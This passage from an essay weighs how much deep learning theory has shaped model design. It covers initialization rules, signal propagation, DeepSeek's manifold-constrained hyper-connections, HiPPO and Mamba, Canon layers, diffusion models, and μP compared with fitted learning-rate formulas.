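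Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering has almost always come before theory: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics. He wrote that theorists naturally choose simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it matters in practice. He also thought that insisting on theory could do harm. In his view, researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because training wasn't guaranteed to converge, and they favoured methods they could prove things about.

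In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that the methods he had likened to alchemy "speed us up." His concern was teaching, not mathematics for its own sake. Experienced engineers had built up intuitions that newcomers could not learn from papers about whole systems, so he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that isolated one point at a time.

Neither man claimed that theory had guided deep learning up to then. LeCun's examples show that an invention can come before its theory, but not how much the theory speeds up later progress. Facebook AI's announcement of the 2021 book quotes him repeating the argument, and also notes that discovering the principles of heat engines led to rapid improvements in them. If LeCun's account of the lost decade is right, theory, or respect for it, once slowed capabilities down. That is plausible but hard to verify, since slow computers and small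 datasets could also explain much of the neglect of neural networks.

### What theorists and critics say now

Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in daily work, but besides scaling laws and the transfer of settings, they list theoretically motivated optimizers and data attribution methods among its uses. Data attribution methods estimate which training examples shaped a particular output, and some use the neural tangent kernel. Simon and colleagues call such results "local theories", which can be useful without explaining the whole model.

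They also answer several objections. One is that decades of effort have produced no theory. They reply that large models are recent, that researchers can now check ideas against them quickly, and that other sciences also took decades. Another objection is that only a model's high-level behaviour matters. They reply that researchers can study a model at several levels, just as physics, biology and psychology all study living things. They also argue that even if AI systems soon work out the theory themselves, people will still need a version they can understand to oversee those systems.

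Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the paper and thought it gave only weak evidence that the theory was useful. He thought the theory had mainly produced more theory, which explained facts that researchers already knew. He made an exception for rules such as μP, but argued that engineers could also find them by experiment or with simple toy models. He also said, based on conversations with deep learning engineers, that academic theories of this kind had not been useful for language models. This evidence is second-hand, Chan doesn't state how many engineers he spoke to, and they may not know where their company's default settings came from. But his account is consistent with what Simon and colleagues concede about everyday work.

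A few days later Chan published a partial retraction, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*. He had thought of μP as the isolated achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, who derived it in his Tensor Programs framework. After more reading and some conversations, he realized that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain on how signals travel through random networks, and that the mean-field limit was part of the same broad tradition. Chan now credited this tradition with cumulative progress and with predictions that had held up in practice.

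He still held his larger claim that theorists were far from explaining why large networks generalize, why particular designs work or which features a network will learn. He also still considered the random-label experiment "genuinely damning" for the older bounds, and saw nothing in the mean-field work that addressed that experiment.

Chan's correction therefore concerns who deserves credit for μP and adds no new practical successes to the list. If μP grew out of a tradition, then even without Yang, someone else in that tradition might have found the same rule somewhat later. That would make Yang's own work less essential but strengthen the case that theory as a whole contributed.

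### Which explanations hold up?

One common explanation is that theorists sought guarantees for the worst case, while engineers care about the data they have. This accounts well for the failure of the classical bounds, which had to cover random labels as well as real ones. But it does not explain the failure of neural tangent kernel theory, which makes precise predictions about typical performance. That theory failed to guide practice because it described the wrong kind of training.

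The lack of a theory of data explains more. No learning method can generalize on completely arbitrary data, so a network's success must depend on some structure in images or text that it can exploit. Theorists have no adequate description of that structure and usually substitute something simple, such as random numbers from a bell curve. They therefore can't say which dataset will produce a better model, and in Patel and Han's experiments, better data gave larger gains than better model recipes. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs a theory of data, alongside a theory of how networks learn from it. Chan doubts that a theory of data would necessarily be more useful in practice than the existing theory. The lack of one can't be the whole explanation, since μP gives rules for the learning rate without describing the data.

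Academic incentives probably slow theorists down, although the evidence is mostly testimony from theorists. Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that conference reviewers tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity. Telgarsky complains that nobody agrees on how to judge theoretical work, and that a useful idea may appear only in a 100-page paper. He also says that theorists are moving into applied work and academics into industry, where outsiders may find it harder to see their contributions. Better incentives might have produced clearer papers and more experiments, but a bound that also covers networks trained on random labels would still be uninformative about networks trained on real ones.

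Engineers didn't wait for theory mainly because experiments were quick. Telgarsky contrasts the slow pace of theoretical work with Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers built from Meta's Llama in three days. An engineer could try batch normalization in an afternoon and see whether the network trained faster, sooner than any theorem could have settled the question. Trial and error is no longer quick when engineers have to set the learning rate of a frontier model. μP, which even Chan allowed as an exception in his first review, addresses that problem.

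## Which model designs owe something to theory?

Researchers trace several widely used designs to mathematics rather than trial and error. The oldest is the rule for setting a network's starting weights. In 2010, when deep networks were still hard to train, Glorot and Bengio's *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* examined why gradient descent did so poorly from random starting weights.

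### Starting weights

As derived earlier, each layer multiplies the typical size of the signal by about σ√n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and σ is the standard deviation of the weights. Ignoring activation functions, L layers multiply it by (σ√n)^L. With 1,000 neurons per layer and σ = 0.1, the signal grows by a factor of about 3.16 per layer, or 10²⁵ over 50 layers. With σ = 0.01, it shrinks by the same factor. The signal stays the same size only if the variance σ² is 1/n. Even weights that are 10 per cent too large make the signal 117 times too large after 50 layers.

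The gradient travels backwards through the same weights, and badly scaled weights make it vanish exponentially with depth, as Fleuret explains in *Parameter initialization*, a set of lecture slides. The gradient at each neuron is a sum of terms from the neurons in the next layer, so the weights must have a variance of one over the number of outputs to keep the gradient's scale steady. Glorot and Bengio compromised with a variance of 2/(inputs + outputs).

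Engineers already used smaller weights in wider networks. The customary rule drew each weight uniformly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. This gives a variance of 1/(3n), but keeping the signal the same size from layer to layer requires 1/n. Each layer therefore shrinks the signal by a factor of √3, or about 16-fold over the five hidden layers that Glorot and Bengio tested. With the corrected variance, the error rate of one such network fell from 27 to 16 per cent on artificial images of shapes, and from 56 to 53 per cent on CIFAR10.

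In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft adapted the Glorot rule to the ReLU activation, which replaces negative inputs with zero. ReLU halves the average squared signal, so with a weight variance of 1/n, only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the signal's amplitude would survive 50 layers. To compensate, they doubled the variance to 2/n. Both rules worked in a 22-layer image classifier, but a 30-layer one learned with the new rule and stalled with the Glorot rule.

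Here the mathematics came first, and its use is easy to confirm because standard deep learning software includes both rules. OpenAI applied the same arithmetic to GPT-2 in 2019. Many of GPT-2's layers add their outputs to a running total, so OpenAI divided the starting weights of those layers by the square root of the number of such layers. The benefit is hard to express as a compute-equivalent gain, because without these rules a network sometimes did not learn at all. But engineers could have found a workable σ for any one network by trying a few values. Batch normalization, which appeared within days of He's rule, also makes the starting weights matter much less.

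### Mean-field signal propagation

Glorot and He each tracked the size of a single signal and assumed that various quantities are independent. Ben Poole and colleagues (2016) and Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) developed a fuller theory by following two inputs through the same random network. In an infinitely wide network, each neuron's summed input follows a bell curve, so they needed to track only the size of the signals and the correlation between them. They called this a mean-field theory, but unlike the mean-field limit discussed earlier, it describes the network before training.

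If the weights have variance s²/n, the important quantity is

χ = s² · average of φ′(z)²

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function and z is a neuron's summed input. Each layer multiplies the squared difference between two similar inputs by about χ, and multiplies the squared gradient by the same factor on the way back. When χ is below 1, the network gradually loses the ability to tell inputs apart, and its gradients vanish. When χ is above 1, tiny differences grow and the gradients explode. The best starting point is the boundary, χ = 1, which the theorists called the edge of chaos.

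The theory also predicts how deep a network can be and still be trained. Differences between inputs fade over a typical distance of −1/ln χ layers, and Schoenholz and colleagues found that networks could be trained at depths up to about six times this distance. For χ = 0.8, the distance is 4.5 layers and the limit is about 27. In 2018 other researchers used the theory to train a 10,000-layer image network without residual connections or normalization.

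Practitioners had little use for this, because the extra depth brought little accuracy and they already had simpler ways to train networks of useful depth. For ReLU networks without biases, χ is s²/2, so the edge of chaos lies at s² = 2, which is He's rule. The theory explained and generalized a setting that engineers already had. Its main practical legacy is μP. Chan points out that μP's central theorem includes some of these layer-by-layer calculations as special cases.

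### Hyper-connections and DeepSeek's constraint

A good start does not guarantee a stable signal, because training changes the weights. Most deep networks since 2015 have therefore used residual connections, in which each layer adds its output to its input:

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l))

The original signal x(l) travels on unaltered, however many layers follow. In 2024 researchers at ByteDance proposed hyper-connections, which replace this single signal with several parallel streams, usually four:

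X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l))

Here X holds all the streams. A combines them into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and the matrix B mixes the streams with one another. The network learns A, B and C. The researchers reported that a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model converged 1.8 times as fast with this design, in runs of 500 billion tokens.

The danger comes from B, because over many layers the original signal is multiplied by many such matrices, and nothing keeps their product from growing. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that when DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter model this way, the loss jumped at about step 12,000, and the product of the mixing matrices amplified some signals by as much as 3,000 times. The model mixed its streams 60 times, so an average growth of about 14 per cent each time would be enough to produce that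 amplification.

DeepSeek's remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires B to be doubly stochastic, meaning it has no negative entries and every row and column sums to 1. If two streams carry the values 3 and 1, and B has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the new values are 2.8 and 1.2. Because each row sums to 1, each new value is a weighted average of the old ones and can't exceed the largest. The total stays at 4 because each column also sums to 1. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so these guarantees hold at any depth. They also hold for gradients, which pass through the same matrices with rows and columns swapped.

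The network enforces the constraint with a procedure from 1967 that makes all the entries positive, then alternately rescales the columns and rows until the sums are close to 1. DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds, so the constraint holds only approximately, and the largest amplification Xie and colleagues measured was about 1.6 instead of 1. Training on 262 billion tokens was stable and ended with a loss 0.021 below that of an ordinary model. The constrained model scored 51.0 on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, compared with 43.8 for the ordinary model and 48.9 for one with unconstrained hyper-connections. Training took 6.7 per cent longer.

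DeepSeek then used mHC in V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* repeats the stability argument and reports that deep stacks of unconstrained hyper-connections were often unstable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* keeps a modified version of mHC. This is unusually good evidence that DeepSeek used the argument, because the company published both the reasoning and the design. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) notes that the original mHC paper contains no theorems, and later proves several. The original argument is still a modest piece of theory in the narrow sense, because it derives a bound on the signal from established properties of matrices.

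It is less clear whether the constraint was necessary. For *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 15-billion-parameter models with different parts fixed or removed. In the table, "reading and writing" refers to A and C, and the score is an average over five benchmarks.

| Reading and writing | Mixing (B) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | None | 1.678 | 52.4 |
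| Learned | Doubly stochastic (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned | Unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Learned | None | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |
| Fixed | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 | 52.5 |

Unconstrained mixing helps by itself, but the constraint removes almost all of that benefit. With reading and writing fixed, constrained mixing does no better than an ordinary residual connection. The benefit of mHC therefore seems to come from learned reading and writing, which work equally well when the streams never mix. At 30 billion parameters, the versions with constrained mixing and with no mixing both reached a loss of 1.561, compared with 1.579 for the ordinary model. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) also finds that mixing in mHC stays close to no mixing.

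In a stress test at ten times the usual learning rate, a 230-billion-parameter mHC model had enormous gradient spikes, while the version without mixing remained stable. Zhang, Qin and colleagues promote a rival design that omits mixing, and the loss differences they report, a few thousandths, could be noise. But Tencent has adopted a version without mixing in its Hy4 preview model, so at least one other developer considers the constraint unnecessary. Theory correctly explained why hyper-connections failed and led to a fix that worked for DeepSeek at very large scale, but simply removing the mixing would apparently have produced nearly the same gain.

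### From optimal memory to Mamba

State-space models began with a question about memory. Suppose a signal u(t) arrives over time, and a network can keep only N numbers to summarize everything it has received. In a 2020 theory called HiPPO, Albert Gu and colleagues let these numbers be the coefficients of a polynomial with N terms, chosen to fit the whole past signal as closely as possible in the least-squares sense. They then worked out how the best coefficients m(t) change as new values arrive:

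dm/dt = A·m(t) + B·u(t)

The matrices A and B depend on the choice of polynomials and on how much weight the fit gives to the distant past. In the version that weights the whole past equally, the right-hand side of the equation is also divided by t. The equation lets the network keep an optimal summary of the signal without storing the signal.

A year later Gu and colleagues built this equation into a network layer called S4, with HiPPO's A as the starting value for training. They reported that replacing a random A with HiPPO's raised accuracy from 60 to 98 per cent in a test where the network read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. S4 also handled sequences of 16,000 steps on which earlier models had done no better than chance. The derivation supplied a matrix that random trials were unlikely to produce, since few people would guess its form.

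Engineers then removed most of the theory. S4 had already dropped the division by t, and no one explained what the matrix computed without it until 2022. That year researchers also found that a diagonal A, which keeps N separate fading memories, worked nearly as well as the full matrix and was much simpler to compute. This work led to H3, which also drew on interpretability research, and then to Mamba in 2023. In Mamba, the current token determines B, the readout and the size of the time step, so the model can retain some inputs and ignore others. Its memory is then no longer the best polynomial fit to the past. In the Mamba paper's ablation, random starting values for A did as well as those derived from HiPPO. Mamba-2 (2024) reduced A further, to a single number for each part of the layer.

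The step from continuous time to separate tokens also became cruder. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* that the standard Mamba software uses a simplified formula for this step, while theoretical work on scaling these layers has assumed the exact formula.

The main benefit of such layers is speed. Attention compares each new token with all earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text, while a state-space layer updates a memory of fixed size. Nvidia researchers compared models with 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens, and found that a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention scored higher than a pure Transformer and could run up to eight times as fast. Several developers have since released hybrids. About 8 per cent of the layers in Nvidia's Nemotron-H are attention layers, and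 Falcon-H1, with up to 34 billion parameters, runs attention and Mamba side by side. Nvidia kept the combination in its Nemotron 3 models, which first appeared in December 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next also combines attention with layers that use a fixed-size memory, but those layers, called Gated DeltaNet, come from research on simplified attention rather than from HiPPO.

These hybrids retain attention because models with only a fixed memory are less reliable at retrieving information from their context. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained Transformers and three kinds of fixed-memory models on a trillion tokens, then gave them five people's birth years and asked for one. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, Transformers with 8 billion parameters answered correctly more than 97 per cent of the time, and the best fixed-memory model 68 per cent. The fixed-memory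 models had ample room for five dates, but training had not taught them to use it reliably.

HiPPO passes the precedence test and is theory in the narrow sense, but today's large models use only a distant descendant of it. The theory probably mattered most as a starting point. It produced a recurrent layer that did well enough on long sequences for researchers to keep improving it, and most of the later improvement came from experiments and attention to hardware. The LSTM and other older recurrent networks also have fixed-size memories, so researchers could plausibly have reached similar designs without HiPPO, though it might have taken longer.

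### Canon layers

Some of what Mamba's machinery does may be simpler than it looks. In a Transformer, only attention carries information from one token to another, even if all a token needs is the word before it. Canon layers provide a direct route. They add to each token's signal h(t) a weighted sum of the current signal and the three before it:

h′(t) = h(t) + w₀h(t) + w₁h(t−1) + w₂h(t−2) + w₃h(t−3)

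The network learns a separate set of weights w for each coordinate of the signal. It does this at four places in every layer, which adds less than 0.2 per cent to the number of parameters.

Allen-Zhu identified the benefit of Canon layers using what he calls a synthetic playground. He trained networks on artificial tasks that each exercise one ability, such as following a chain of several links to find an answer. On these tasks, networks with fewer than 100 million parameters showed clear differences between designs. In ordinary training on web text, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the benefit of Canon layers was generally smaller than the variation between runs with different random starts. An engineer who tested them only that way might well have rejected them.

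The benefit became visible in larger runs. Allen-Zhu compared Transformers with and without Canon layers in eight matched pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the Canon version had the higher benchmark average every time. At 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, it scored 62.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the ordinary model scored 60.6. It reached the ordinary model's final score with about 28 per cent fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 1.4. The extra layers lengthen each training step by 2 or 3 per cent. The saving was similar at the three model sizes tested, which is encouraging, but those sizes span a narrow range. The two versions also used different position encodings, so the Canon layers may not account for all of the gain.

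Adding Canon layers to fixed-memory models also let the simplest of them, gated linear attention, catch up with Gated DeltaNet and overtake Mamba-2 on standard benchmarks. Allen-Zhu concludes that the more elaborate memory rules mostly serve to mix information between neighbouring tokens. He halved Mamba-2's usual depth and added a component to match the other models, so this conclusion may not apply to the standard version.

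Canon layers don't count as theory in the narrow sense, because nobody derived the design or its gain. They don't come from a fitted law either, so they fit the broad definition only if it is extended to include controlled experiments that isolate a cause. That extension is reasonable for judging risk, because the playground correctly predicted results for models a hundred times larger, at between a hundredth and a thousandth of the cost per run. This is much of what developers would want from a theory.

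However, H3 and Mamba had already mixed neighbouring tokens in one place, as had Primer, a 2021 Transformer variant that Google researchers found by automated search. The synthetic tasks added evidence of how much this mixing matters and where to put it. Since Allen-Zhu released his results, two much larger open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), have included similar layers. They place the layers differently than he does, and the resemblance alone doesn't establish that he influenced them. The measurements also come from the design's inventor, although he has published the code and training curves.

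### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have the clearest theoretical origin of any major design. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced them in 2015 in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. He and co-author Surya Ganguli also co-wrote both early papers on signal propagation.

The idea comes from the physics of systems that gradually lose their structure, such as a drop of ink spreading in water. Take an image x₀ and repeatedly add a little noise:

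x(t) = √(1 − β)·x(t−1) + √β·ε

where ε is fresh random noise and β is a small number that can vary from step to step. If the pixels start with variance 1, they keep it, because (1 − β) + β = 1, but less and less of the original image remains. With a common choice of 1,000 steps and β rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, about 0.6 per cent of its amplitude survives. The result is practically pure noise, which is easy to generate.

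To create an image, the model has to run this process backwards. A result from the 1940s shows that when the forward steps are small enough, the reverse steps also follow bell curves. The network therefore only has to learn the centre and spread of each one, whereas learning steps that could take any form would be hopeless. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used this to derive a training objective, a bound on the probability that the model assigns to real images. Their samples were promising but didn't match those from the best methods of the time, and few people followed up the work for several years.

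In 2019, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon arrived at a similar method in a different way. They trained a network to estimate the score, the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable. Earlier theory had shown that a network can learn the score by learning to remove noise. To generate an image, their method starts with noise and follows the score while the noise level falls.

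Jonathan Ho and colleagues connected the two approaches in 2020 and made diffusion competitive. They trained a network to predict the noise in an image and used the squared error as the loss. In the loss they derived, this error was weighted differently at different noise levels. When they dropped the weights, the Fréchet distance, a statistical measure of how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 13.5 to 3.2 on CIFAR10, with a network of only 36 million parameters. The process and the form of the objective thus came from theory, but they learned by experiment that a simpler objective produced better pictures.

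The score-based account later helped make generation faster. In 2021 Song and colleagues showed that both methods approximate the same kind of equation in continuous time, and that a version of the equation without randomness produces images from the same distribution. Researchers could then use standard numerical equation solvers. A related method from late 2020 had already generated images 10 to 50 times faster than Ho's procedure.

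By 2021 OpenAI's diffusion models had overtaken the best adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another tries to detect them. The diffusion models' Fréchet distance on ImageNet, where lower is better, was 4.6, compared with 7.0 for the adversarial networks. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, took about 150,000 A100 chip-hours to train. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo extended diffusion to video. The theory clearly came first, prominent developers acknowledged using it, and image quality improved greatly.

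Models that don't use diffusion have also produced good images. In 2022 Google published Imagen, a diffusion model, and Parti, which generates images token by token, within about a month of each other. They scored almost the same on a standard test, with Fréchet distances of 7.27 and 7.23, although Parti's largest version had 20 billion parameters, far more than Imagen's image networks. In 2025 OpenAI replaced diffusion with token-by-token generation for GPT-4o's images in ChatGPT. Without diffusion, image models would probably still have become good, but they might have needed more computation. Diffusion would have been harder to replace in video, where a token-by-token model has to produce very long sequences.

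Diffusion models had two theoretical sources, the 2015 paper's analogy with thermodynamics and Song and Ermon's score-based method. Without the analogy, the score-based method might still have led to much the same models. That weakens the claim that the 2015 paper was indispensable, but not the claim that theory was, since both sources relied on theory. Diffusion has had a smaller effect on general AI models, because most of them still write text one token at a time.

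## Did the theory of wide networks, μP, improve large training runs?

μP is the best candidate for a gain from theory in language models. It is a set of rules for adjusting starting weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived it in 2020 while studying which networks still learn features when their width is infinite. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues turned it into a way to tune large models with little compute.

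Under the standard parametrization (the usual rules for setting starting weights and learning rates), the best learning rate changes with a network's width. In a simple image classifier, it moved by about a factor of ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results in the widest one, or made training diverge. The same happened with transformers. With μP, the best rate stayed nearly constant, so a developer could find it on a narrow network and use it on a wide one.

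### Why hidden layers need a smaller learning rate

The Adam optimizer, on which AdamW is based, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Each weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however large or small its gradient is. Take a hidden neuron that computes h = Σ wⱼxⱼ from n inputs, each about 1 in size, and suppose that a training example calls for a larger h. Adam raises wⱼ by about η where xⱼ is positive and lowers it by about η where xⱼ is negative. The neuron's output changes by

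Δh ≈ Σ η·sign(xⱼ)·xⱼ = η Σ |xⱼ| ≈ ηn

Every term changes h in the same direction, so the total change grows in proportion to n. With η = 0.001, one step changes h by about 0.26 at width 256. At width 4,096 it changes h by about 4.1, several times the size of the signal. To keep the change the same size as width grows, η must shrink as 1/n. Starting weights only have to shrink as 1/√n, because their signs are random and the terms partly cancel.

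The embedding layer, by contrast, can keep the same learning rate at every width. It stores n numbers for each token and looks them up when the token appears. A step changes each number by about η, and the layer doesn't add these changes together, so their effect doesn't grow with width. The same holds for the adjustable factors in LayerNorm, each of which multiplies a single number.

The output layer adds up n signals, so its learning rate must also fall as 1/n. Its starting weights must be smaller than usual too. Training shifts the hidden signals in line with these weights, so the n resulting changes to the output have the same sign and add up to about ns, where s is the typical size of a weight. With the usual s = 1/√n, the total change grows as √n. μP sets s to 1/n, which makes the variance 1/n² and stops the change from growing with n.

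μP makes a similar correction to attention, dividing each attention score by k instead of by √k as the 2017 Transformer does. Dividing by √k is right only if the two lists of k numbers used to compute the score are independent. Training makes them correlated, so the undivided score grows in proportion to k.

Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network doesn't solve the problem, because a rate low enough to keep the outputs and attention scores from growing too large leaves the embeddings of a wide network almost untrained. Even with the best single rate, Yang and colleagues' widest Transformer did worse under the standard parametrization than under μP.

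In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same learning rates with a shorter argument. They require each weight matrix, and each update to it, to have a spectral norm (the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector) of about √(outputs/inputs). For a hidden layer with n inputs and n outputs, this target is 1. An Adam update with learning rate η has a norm of about ηn, so η must be proportional to 1/n. For the embedding layer, the update has a norm of about η√n and the target is √n, so η stays constant. For the output layer, the update norm is also about η√n, but the target is 1/√n, so η must be proportional to 1/n. Muon, the optimizer DeepSeek used for most of V4-Pro, controls the spectral norm directly.

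The original derivation assumes that the number of training steps stays finite as the width goes to infinity, that updates line up fully with the signals they act on, and that the dataset stays the same size. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) points out that real training breaks all three assumptions. Large runs take many more steps than a layer has neurons, updates line up only partially with the signals, and developers usually give larger models more data.

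Yang and colleagues identified another gap in the theory. The small model must be wide enough that more width would barely change its best learning rate, but its loss must still be far from the large model's, or there would be no point in training the large one. Their experiments found widths that meet both conditions, but they could not explain why in theory. The derivation gives good reasons to try μP, but only large training runs can show that it works.

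### From width 256 to width 4,096

Kalra and Barkeshli write both sets of rules in the same form, where the rules differ in four ways. Their version of the standard parametrization divides every learning rate by the width. This is generous to the standard parametrization, because commonly used software leaves the rate unchanged unless the developer changes it. The last two columns of the table show the change when a network becomes 16 times as wide.

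| Setting | Standard rule | μP rule | Standard, 256 to 4,096 | μP, 256 to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 1/n | Constant | Divide by 16 | No change |
| LayerNorm learning rate | 1/n | Constant | Divide by 16 | No change |
| Variance of the last layer's starting weights | 1/n | 1/n² | Divide by 16 | Divide by 256 |
| Factor applied to attention scores | 1/√k | 1/k | Divide by 4 | Divide by 16 |

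Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 3.2 × 10⁻³ for all layers. At width 4,096, both sets of rules give the hidden layers a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The standard rules also lower the embeddings' rate to 2 × 10⁻⁴, while μP keeps it at 3.2 × 10⁻³. The last row of the table assumes that k grows with the width. Many developers instead widen a Transformer by adding attention heads of a fixed size, in which case neither rule changes the factor.

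To use μP, a developer builds the large model and a small proxy by the same rules, searches for good settings on the proxy, and copies them to the large model. Yang and colleagues found that this works for the learning rate and its schedule, the starting weights, and constant multipliers inside the network. It does not work well for dropout and other settings that mainly prevent overfitting, because their best values also depend on the amount of data. The theory covers only changes in width. Only experiments supported copying settings to a deeper model, a larger batch or a longer run, and copying to a deeper model failed for Transformers that normalize signals after each block.

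### The original experiments

The most careful test used a small translation model with 40 million parameters. Yang and colleagues compared tuning this model directly with tuning a 4-million-parameter proxy and transferring the settings using μP. They gave both methods the same amount of compute, which allowed five trials on the full model or 64 on the proxy, and repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with the proxy and 35.00 without it. When they copied settings from the proxy without μP, training diverged.

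They then applied the method to BERT-large, a 350-million-parameter language model that learns by filling in missing words. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a proxy with 13 million parameters, training each for a tenth of the usual number of steps. The whole search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the settings it found, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683 and 87.0 per cent accuracy on a test of logical inference, compared with 1.731 and 86.3 per cent for a well-tuned published version. Trying all 256 combinations on BERT-large would have required 256 training runs, but no developer would have done that, so the realistic saving is smaller than this comparison suggests.

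The largest target model was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Its proxy had the same depth, a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters. Searching for settings on the proxy used 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a version trained with the original GPT-3 settings. It roughly matched the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 across a range of tests, but did worse than the published 6.7-billion-parameter model on one word-prediction test when the prompt included examples.

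Taken at face value, this is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.8. A 13-billion-parameter model needs about 1.94 times as much compute to train on the same number of tokens, and the search added 7 per cent to the smaller model's compute. But *Tensor Programs V* discloses two flaws in the comparison. The μP model used a newer way of encoding the distance between tokens, which the researchers mistakenly left out of the retrained comparison model. The μP model also ran into numerical trouble and often diverged, so they trained it with 32-bit arithmetic, while the comparison model used 16-bit. They lacked the resources to repeat the run, so the share of the gain that came from μP is unknown. Some of that share would be the benefit of a thorough search, and a developer might have got that benefit in another way.

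### Which developers have used it?

OpenAI had direct experience with μP. The GPT-3 experiment ran on an updated version of GPT-3's code, and five of the ten people who wrote *Tensor Programs V* are also listed as authors on OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. That report lists the paper in its references but never cites it in the text. This is good evidence that people who worked on GPT-4 knew how to use μP, and weaker evidence that they used it to set GPT-4's learning rate.

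Yang helped found xAI in 2023. The code that xAI released for its Grok-1 model in 2024 multiplies the embeddings, attention scores and outputs by fixed numbers, as many μP implementations do. The values of those numbers are weaker evidence that xAI used μP. The embedding multiplier is 78.4, the square root of the model's width of 6,144, and the original Transformer also multiplied its embeddings by the square root of its width. The attention multiplier is 0.088, or 1/√128, which follows the standard rule for vectors of 128 numbers rather than μP's rule. xAI could still have used μP's learning rates, but the released code doesn't include the training procedure.

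When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it described a technique called MetaP for setting each layer's learning rate and starting weights. Meta reported that the chosen settings transferred well across different batch sizes, widths, depths and amounts of training data. It gave no formulas and did not explain how it had derived the technique. MetaP's name and purpose suggest that it descends from μP, but Meta might have fitted some of the rules to experiments instead of deriving them from theory.

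Smaller developers have been more open. In 2023 the chip company Cerebras trained μP versions of its Cerebras-GPT models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. Chickering and colleagues report that developers have since used μP for direct transfer to models with at least 13 billion parameters. In 2025 the Falcon-H1 team reported using a customized version for its models, which have up to 34 billion. These models are all well below the frontier. Overall, some frontier developers have probably used μP or something close to it, but the evidence doesn't show how many did or how much they gained.

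Some developers chose another method. DeepSeek fitted a formula to experiments to choose the learning rate for a language model it released in 2024.

### Fitting a formula instead

The rival method is to measure the best learning rate for several small models and extrapolate. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared it with μP in unusually large runs. To build their formula, they trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens each, using six or seven learning rates per model. For each size, they fitted a parabola to the loss as a function of the logarithm of the learning rate and took its lowest point. They also fitted a power law to each loss curve, which let them estimate the results of longer runs. The best learning rate came out as

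η ∝ N^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with ten times as many parameters needs a learning rate 40 per cent lower, and ten times as much data lowers it by 55 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods by training models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At each size, they set one model's learning rate with the formula and copied the other model's settings from a 2-billion-parameter proxy using an extended form of μP. The formula model scored higher throughout training at both sizes. After another 100 billion tokens of training with a falling learning rate, the 4-billion-parameter formula model scored 43.5 per cent on MMLU and the μP model 42.2 per cent. On a Chinese equivalent, they scored 42.8 and 40.6 per cent.

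This is the best public evidence against μP at scale, but it is a weak test of the rule for width. The 4-billion-parameter target was only 1.5 times as wide as its proxy, and the 12-billion-parameter target was twice as wide, compared with 16 times in the GPT-3 experiment. When the width changes so little, the rule makes only small adjustments, and errors in the other rules or in the search on the proxy can decide the result. The gaps are also modest, given that guessing on these tests scores 25 per cent.

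The runs used to fit the formula took about 4.4 × 10²¹ operations by the 6ND approximation, with N counting only the active parameters. Training the 12-billion-parameter model took less, about 3.9 × 10²¹. A developer can reuse the formula for several models, including much larger ones, without repeating these runs, provided the formula still holds for them. Kalra and Barkeshli warn that such formulas may fail outside the range in which researchers fitted them.

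### Why the standard parametrization held up

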